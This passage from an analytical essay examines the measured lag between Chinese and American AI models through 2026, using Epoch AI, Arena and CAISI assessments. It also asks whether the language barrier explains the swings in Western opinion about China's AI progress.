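| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 133.1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.2 | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1-mini | 4.3 | 2.1% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | o3 | 6.7 | 2.8% |
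| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 149.2 | GPT-5 | 8.5 | 7.7% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 5.3 | 3.2% |

Chinese models' lag behind the American leaders fell most steeply in 2024, before most Western commentators had heard of DeepSeek. Qwen2.5 was about as close to the leaders in September 2024 as R1 was the following January. Qwen2.5's three-month lag is approximate, because the model only just scored within a point of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a slightly lower score would have made the lag four months. R1 narrowed the gap for a while, but the lag then grew again as American companies kept advancing (IEEE ComSoc, *China’s open source AI models to capture a larger share*, 2026).

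The lag in months and the percentage gap in score, shown in the two right-hand columns, do not move together. Qwen2-72B was 15 months behind but only 2.7 percent short, while Kimi K3 was five months behind and 3.2 percent short. This is because the best American scores rose by about 6 points a year before reasoning models and about 14 a year afterwards, so the same gap in score corresponded to a longer lag in the earlier period.

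Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 reported a gap of 2.7 percent between the best American and Chinese models as of March 2026, down from 31.6 percent in May 2023. The 2.7 percent figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. *AI Race 2026*, an online guide that reproduces the ratings, lists the best American model at 1,503 and the best Chinese one at 1,464 (Tripathi, 2026), a difference of 39 points, or 2.7 percent of the Chinese model's rating.

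But an Arena rating has no natural zero, so only differences between ratings are meaningful. Under the usual formula, a model that is 39 points ahead should win 1/(1 + 10^(−39/400)), or about 56 percent, of the votes. If Arena subtracted 1,000 from every rating, this prediction would stay the same, but the gap would grow from 2.7 percent to 8.4 percent. The percentage therefore depends on where the scale starts, although voters did slightly prefer the American model. Epoch AI's scale also has an arbitrary starting point, so the percentages in the table have the same fault. The choice of unit still affects how the gap sounds, from a tie at 2.7 percent to a comfortable lead at seven months. According to AEI, a witness from a think tank close to the Trump administration told a congressional hearing that spring that China was generally considered to be about seven months behind.

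### CAISI's eight months

In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek's new model, V4 Pro, and concluded that it was about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). DeepSeek's own results put it level with American models only two months old.

CAISI used a method from school examinations that estimates the ability of pupils and the difficulty of questions at the same time. In CAISI's version, the probability that a model solves a task depends only on the difference between the model's ability and the task's difficulty. CAISI ran nine benchmarks in five fields, gave each field equal weight and found the abilities and difficulties that best fitted the results. V4 Pro scored 800 points, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. A lead of 200 points means about three times the odds of solving a given task.

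The result depends heavily on the choice of tests. V4 Pro scored 96 or 97 percent on all three mathematics benchmarks, almost level with GPT-5.5. It fell far behind on two tests that its developers could not have trained on. On one, which involves rewriting software in another programming language, it scored 44 percent to GPT-5.5's 78. On the other, a set of abstract puzzles, it scored 46 percent to 79. Weighting the five fields differently would also have changed the estimated lag. Outsiders cannot check the unpublished tests, and CAISI belongs to a department whose head had already declared that American AI dominates. CAISI also estimated V4 Pro's cybersecurity score from only part of the cybersecurity benchmark.

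However, CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, whereas a company can choose which results to publish. Epoch AI's scores also support the finding, placing V4 Pro level with GPT-5, the same model CAISI named, and eight and a half months behind. The finding is weaker as a measure of China, because Epoch AI gave a higher score to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days before V4 Pro. By the same rule, Kimi K2.6 was about six and a half months behind.

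The Decoder, a German technology site, reported CAISI's result as a sign that the gap was widening. The New York Times reported in May that new models from Anthropic and OpenAI had extended the American lead, according to AI Directory (2026). Some Chinese developers agreed. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, had told a meeting in Beijing that the gap "may be widening", Egypt Independent reported. But *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence analysts found the gap had shrunk from 9 percent in May to 6 percent in June, the smallest they had recorded.

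### Kimi K3 and another reversal

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The next day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared that "America's commanding lead in advanced AI is gone." Analysts quoted in Shen's *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety in Silicon Valley* (2026) described a gap of weeks. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, titled a report "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) also described a larger past gap than most pessimists had in 2023, saying China had been "up to five years behind" rather than two or three.

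K3 beat every American model in Arena's test of building web pages. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) found that it came second only to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a private benchmark of office work. Axios wrote that K3 cost 40 percent less than Anthropic's Opus 4.8, but Artificial Analysis found that it cost more to run on the office tasks and took nearly an hour on each.

On Epoch AI's index, K3 was about five months behind the leading American models. Claims that it was only weeks behind came from comparing it with Opus 4.8, which was seven weeks old and had almost the same score but had never been the best American model. K3's score was uncertain by two or three points either way, so the lag could be anywhere from about four to seven months if the American scores were exact. The lag was shorter than V4 Pro's and close to the range of the previous two years. Axios itself warned that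 newer American models could widen the gap somewhat, and mentioned Anthropic's accusation that Moonshot had trained its models on the answers of American ones, a practice known as distillation.

A week after the release, CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, jointly published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so 20 times on average.

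The two institutes tested only hacking, so their results do not show how far behind K3 was in general. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested distillation as a possible reason for the weakness. CAISI came closest to giving an overall figure for another Chinese model, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released a month before K3. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged the model similar to GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

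Optimism about China lasted into the autumn. In September the Associated Press reported that China appeared to be erasing the American lead, and quoted Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University calling the gap "narrow and fragile" (Chan and Castillo, *As the world debates the risks of AI, China closes the technology gap*, 2026). In October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record.

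Then, at the end of October, Artificial Analysis added harder reasoning problems, real software engineering and more questions that developers cannot see in advance to its tests. Moonshot's latest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had ranked fourth in the world under the old tests. By early December it was twelfth, and no Chinese model was in the top ten. It scored 47 points, 28 percent below the 65 of the leader, Claude Fable 5.2.

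The Chinese AI entrepreneur 祁 (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American large models ahead again?"), thought the new tests were fairer because they may have exposed a gap that older benchmarks had hidden. 祁 also suggested that American companies were pulling away because they were using AI to improve their own models and making distillation harder. Gul had argued a week earlier that China's strength lay in having dozens of good developers against three American champions, which a ranking of the best models cannot show. K3.1 Pro dropped eight places when the questions changed, so its fall is poor evidence that China lost ground in the autumn and more likely shows that October's 3 percent figure was too flattering.

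## Does the language gap explain the swings?

Specialists on Chinese AI have often blamed Western misjudgements on language. Most Chinese AI researchers read English, while few Western observers read Chinese. Western opinion therefore depends on whatever someone happens to translate and on events too big to miss. If this language gap caused the alarm of 2017, the dismissal of 2023 and the surprise of 2025, more translation should have prevented all three.

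### Ng, Ding and the "one-way mirror"

Andrew Ng, then Baidu's chief scientist, made the argument early in 2017, months before the national plan. *China's Artificial-Intelligence Boom* (2017), an article in The Atlantic, reports that after a conference in Barcelona he saw Chinese write-ups of the talks circulate at once but never found any in English. He said Chinese researchers knew what was happening in the English-speaking world, "but the opposite is not true". Baidu had launched machine translation based on neural networks and beaten human accuracy in speech recognition, yet Google and Microsoft got far more publicity for the same achievements. But Ng had an interest in winning Baidu more credit, and American journalists would probably have written more about Google even without the language gap.

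Jeffrey Ding tried to narrow the gap. While researching his 2018 report, he found a 500-page book on AI strategy by Tencent and a government institute that few Western analysts had read, and he began emailing translated chapters to colleagues. In McKinsey Global Institute's *Forward Thinking on China and artificial intelligence with Jeffrey Ding*, he explained that the emails grew into ChinAI, a weekly newsletter of translated Chinese writing on AI. One of the podcast's hosts compared the flow of information to a "one-way mirror". DigiChina, CSET and the newsletter ChinaTalk also publish translations.

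In 2019 Ding used the language gap to explain why Westerners overestimated China. The China Project's *Hype and reality in Chinese artificial intelligence* summarised five lessons he had drawn from the newsletter, which then had 48 issues. The first two were that the two research communities had an "asymmetrical understanding" of each other and that Westerners had a "hyped-up view" of China's abilities. Chinese writers had already reported, in Chinese, that most of the country's AI giants had smaller research teams and less sophisticated algorithms than people believed.

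After DeepSeek's success, an opinion column in The Cipher Brief, *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, used a similar argument to explain why Westerners had underestimated China. It pointed out that Chinese media had published glowing profiles of the company since 2023, with details down to the size of its office. Yet senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations said that DeepSeek had surprised them.

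### How few Americans study Chinese

The number of Western AI analysts who read Chinese is unknown, so student numbers are only a rough guide. Open Doors' *Country and Area Facts and Figures 2025* (2026) counted 11,639 Americans studying in China in 2018/19, 211 in 2021/22 and 1,749 in 2023/24. The peak was nearly 15,000 in 2011/12, according to The PIE News' *US to face “critical shortage” of expertise on China* (2026). Camp's *Where Will the Next Generation of China Hands Come From?* reports that the American ambassador asked his staff for a count before he left Beijing in January 2025, and that they contacted Chinese universities and found 1,104 American students.

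In 2023/24 the United States had 277,398 Chinese students, or about 159 for every American studying in China. Five years earlier the ratio was 32 to one.

The pandemic emptied the American programmes, and most of the students never came back. *America's China Talent Challenge* (2026), a report by USCET, which promotes educational exchange, attributes this to suspended federal scholarships, state laws against dealings with China, Chinese visa refusals and students' fear of losing a future security clearance. It predicts a critical shortage of experts within a decade, as people with long experience of China retire.

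Chinese classes in the United States shrank much less. College enrolments in Chinese fell by 14.3 percent between 2016 and 2021, and graduate enrolments fell from 1,266 to 892, according to Modern Language Association figures quoted by Pinyin News. But enrolments in all foreign languages fell by 16.6 percent, so Americans were not giving up Chinese in particular.

These figures confirm that the gap is wide, but their timing doesn't match the swings. The alarm about China spread while more than 11,000 Americans a year were studying there. The collapse in their numbers came too late to explain the mistakes of 2023, because few students who missed a year in Beijing in 2021 would have been advising Congress two years later. Ding left Shanghai for Iowa at three and kept up his Chinese at weekend classes. The United States also had plenty of people who could read both languages, including more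 than a quarter of a million Chinese students at its universities, but most of them were not writing the articles and reports that shaped opinion in Washington.

### What a lasting gap can explain

Few Western observers read Chinese in any of these periods. Because the language gap stayed roughly the same, it cannot by itself explain why they overestimated China in 2018 and underestimated it in 2023, but it could have made their opinions unstable.

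The language gap reduces the amount of evidence an observer has, which makes each change of opinion larger but does not determine its direction. Suppose an observer estimates China's lag by averaging the available evidence. If three pieces of evidence average 30 months and the observer then reads about a Chinese model only four months behind, the estimate falls to 23.5 months. With 49 earlier pieces and the same average, it falls only to 29.5. The direction of the change depends on whether the new evidence suggests a longer or shorter lag than the current average.

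The model is crude, because in a fast-moving field old evidence deserves less weight than new. But someone who followed Chinese models through 2024 would have seen Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-V3 before R1, and would have changed their estimate in several small steps.

The language gap could also affect which evidence reaches Western readers. If only official plans and company boasts got through, Westerners would always overestimate China, so the gap can explain both overestimates and underestimates only if the evidence that gets through changes over time. It did change. The most visible events were China's AI plan and AlphaGo in 2017; Baidu's prerecorded demonstration in early 2023; and DeepSeek's place at the top of Apple's download chart in January 2025. The language gap helps explain why single events like these counted for so much. DeepSeek's success was also unusual, and one speaker in ChinaTalk's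 discussion *DeepSeek* warned against drawing a larger pattern from it too quickly.

### Whether readers of Chinese judged better

If language were the main problem, people who read Chinese should have made better judgements throughout. Ding did in 2018, when he put China's AI potential at about half of America's. His Chinese helped him understand that the 2017 plan's trillion yuan was a target for output, and how Chinese strategists saw their own position. In the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Jeff Ding on China, its AI dream*, he said that after the plan many Western observers thought they had to catch up with China, while Chinese strategists thought China was behind because the Obama administration had issued three papers on AI in 2016. But several figures in his index, such as chip production and conference presentations, required no Chinese.

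Kai-Fu Lee does not fit the hypothesis well. Few people writing for Americans had better access to Chinese companies, yet his book did more than any other to spread the belief that China would overtake the United States. He also had a fund invested in Chinese AI.

By 2023 Ding no longer had an advantage. He and Jenny Xiao had again used Chinese sources, but they and Helen Toner concluded that China trailed by years. Microsoft's Brad Smith, who cited no Chinese sources, gave an estimate closer to the lag Epoch AI later measured.

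This handful of people is too small to prove anything about the value of reading Chinese, but their record suggests that Chinese sources helped in 2018 because Chinese writers were more sceptical of their own industry than Americans were. After ChatGPT, Chinese writers were still sceptical, and Western analysts who relied on them became too pessimistic about China's AI.

### What people in China believed

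The Chinese researchers whom Toner, Xiao and Ding consulted in 2023 put the gap at about two years or more, as did Joe Tsai of Alibaba a year later. Epoch AI has not measured a lag that long since 2023.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was not much more optimistic. In a July 2024 interview, later translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, he said that people in China often spoke of a gap of "one or two years" but that the real difference was between originality and imitation. He estimated that weaker model design and training methods doubled the computing power the best Chinese developers needed compared with the world's best, and that less efficient use of data doubled it again, to four times as much. The range of one or two years fitted the lag at the time, but two months later Qwen2.5 cut it to about three months. A Western analyst who read the interview on the day it appeared would still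 not have learned that China was about to catch up so quickly.

Other people in China had not expected much of DeepSeek. Fortune (2025) reported that one of Liang's business partners thought only giants such as ByteDance and Alibaba could build the 10,000-chip cluster Liang talked about. In an interview translated by CSET, the Shanghai newspaper Liberation Daily asked the scientist Mu-ming Poo about DeepSeek's "emergence out of nowhere".

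Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, found that China's leaders had also changed their minds repeatedly. Between 2017 and early 2020 they thought China was catching up, so they encouraged investment and regulated little. By 2020 Chinese companies dominated the global facial recognition market, and many in the Communist Party believed that China had largely caught up or moved ahead in key areas. ChatGPT destroyed that confidence and DeepSeek restored it, although the analysts describe the leaders as "seemingly surprised" by DeepSeek's R1 model.

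| Period | Common Western view | View of China's leaders, according to Carnegie |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | China may soon overtake | China is still catching up |
| Early 2020 to late 2022 | China is a growing threat | China has largely caught up |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | China is years behind | China has fallen behind |
| From early 2025 | China is close or level | China has largely closed the gap |

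The two columns clearly differ only in the first period, when Ding's translations were most useful. After ChatGPT and again after DeepSeek, Chinese leaders changed their views in the same direction as Western commentators, even though the leaders faced no language barrier. The comparison is imperfect because the Carnegie analysts infer the leaders' confidence partly from how strictly the leaders regulated technology companies, which they might have done for other reasons. Still, the comparison makes the language gap an unlikely explanation for the direction of the later swings.

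The Chinese reaction to the Obama administration's AI papers also suggests that the language gap does not fully explain the swings. Chinese strategists could read the papers in the original, and one of the papers reported that China had overtaken the United States in the number of journal articles on deep learning. The strategists still concluded that China was behind. In 2017, the Chinese government's own plan left Americans feeling that the United States was behind.

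### How much of the evidence was in English

Much of what Western commentators missed was available in English. Brookings misreported the 2017 plan's output target even though DigiChina had translated the plan. DeepSeek published its technical papers in English, and anyone could download and test its models.

Western specialists did read those papers. In May 2024 DeepSeek released V2, which cost users about a seventieth as much as OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. It used a new form of attention, the part of a language model that relates each word to the others. This version needed only 5 to 13 percent as much memory as the usual design. The chief analyst of SemiAnalysis thought the V2 paper might be the best of the year. Andrew Carr, a former OpenAI employee, used the paper's training setup for his own models. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted that Chinese models would become as serious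 a force as Chinese drones and electric cars.

The Chinese interviewer quoted all three Western specialists to her readers in July 2024, six months before most Americans had heard of DeepSeek. So the asymmetry Ng described was real. But Americans outside a small circle had also overlooked what these specialists were saying in English.

Some useful evidence was available only in Chinese. On 23 May 2023, the business outlet Waves published *The Madness of High-Flyer*, Liang's first public interview, by the journalist 于 (2023). In 2021, before the export controls, Liang's hedge fund, High-Flyer, had spent 1 billion yuan on a computer with about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, enough by the usual estimate to train a large model from scratch. According to a Chinese magazine that 于 cited, no more than five companies in China had that many. Liang said he would hire young researchers in China, study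 basic questions and publish most of the results. Toner, Xiao and Ding's article appeared the following month. The interview was a reason to doubt that Chinese developers would soon run out of computing power or do nothing but imitate, though it could not have shown how good DeepSeek's models would be.

### Translation and the stock market

The history of Liang's second interview shows how little translation alone changed opinion. Waves published the interview on 17 July 2024. ArnoldIT's *Chinese AI Lab Deepseek Grinds Ahead…Allegedly* (2024), a post on an American technology blog, quoted ChinaTalk's translation on 31 December. The interview was therefore available in English at least three weeks before R1's full release. ChinaTalk had introduced DeepSeek as "the Chinese AI lab to watch."

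The translation did affect some specialists. One reader, who had told ChinaTalk in October 2023 that China would lag for a while, commented below it that the prediction was worth reconsidering. But general opinion did not change until DeepSeek's app became popular and Nvidia's shares fell on 27 January 2025. Journalists looked for what Liang had said because the market had fallen. Fortune (2025) quoted the interview the same day, from another English version. A day later *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, a Reuters profile, noted that Liang had given only two interviews, both to Waves.

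Translators still made a difference once people were paying attention. Without their work, reporters in January 2025 would have had little to go on beyond DeepSeek's papers and a share price. Translators had also helped specialists correct the hype of 2018, but they didn't reach enough people to change the general view in either 2018 or 2024.

### Rival explanations

Opinion changed partly because the gap itself changed. OpenAI had a substantial lead after GPT-4, but in 2024 Chinese labs' lag fell to a few months. Many of those who revised their view in 2025 were correcting an estimate that had once been roughly right. The narrowing lag explains the direction of the last swing better than language does. It does not explain why opinion shifted so late, since most of the narrowing came before R1, or why so many people moved from "years behind" to "level" when neither was accurate.

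Observers also changed what they measured. In 2017 China and the United States had almost equal numbers of papers accepted at the AAAI conference, while Ng still credited Americans with the cleverest new network designs, and both observations could be true. Ding complained in the McKinsey podcast that people who talked about an AI race could rarely say what the countries were racing for. The shift from counting papers and data to comparing chatbots explains much of the turn after ChatGPT. But by 2024 Schmidt and most others were comparing the best models, and they still disagreed about whether the gap was months or years.

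Interests influenced what people said. American companies had reasons to play up the threat from China, and Toner, Xiao and Ding had a reason to play it down. Even The Cipher Brief's column explaining the DeepSeek surprise called for more intelligence resources for foreign technology. But interests explain which claims people repeated better than they explain what people believed. Investors had strong reasons to estimate China's progress correctly, and DeepSeek still surprised them.

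Americans also have a record of overestimating their rivals. In 1960 John F. Kennedy campaigned on a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, but by late 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviets had very few long-range missiles. This habit could explain the alarm of 2017 but not the dismissal of 2023. Toner, Xiao and Ding cited the missile gap as a warning against exaggeration and then underestimated China, so knowing about the habit may have encouraged the opposite mistake. Many Americans had made that mistake during the Cold War too, when they underestimated Soviet technology before Sputnik.

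Inattention explains more of the surprise in 2025 than any of these factors. Ferguson (2025) argued in *The crisis in Western AI is real* that China's progress was well known to AI researchers and "even to the interested public", because Chinese companies published papers, released software and talked to American researchers. Ferguson wanted a large government programme to keep the West ahead, but the reception of DeepSeek's V2 paper supports the claim that China's progress was well known. American intelligence agencies employ people who read Chinese, and some Pentagon staff had reportedly used DeepSeek's chatbot by the autumn of 2024. The Cipher Brief's column blamed the agencies' focus on traditional security threats, which still took up most of their resources.

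Language and inattention are hard to separate completely, because people pay less attention to what takes effort to read. Other barriers affect even reporters who follow Chinese technology full time. Viola Zhou of the news site Rest of World told the Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025 that foreign outlets struggle to get visas for their reporters and that Chinese executives avoid the English-language press for fear of becoming part of a story about US–China rivalry. Before DeepSeek, Zhou too had believed that China's best researchers tended to end up in the United States.

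English coverage of Liang sped up after he became famous, which suggests that attention matters. In 2024 his interview took months to reach English readers. In 2026 a record of his private talk to investors on 20 May became public, and OODA Loop's *DeepSeek’s Liang Wenfeng Breaks His Silence* summarised it in English the same day. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* then analysed the leaked minutes in detail. Better machine translation may have helped, but the main difference was that Americans now knew who Liang was, not that more of them could read Chinese.
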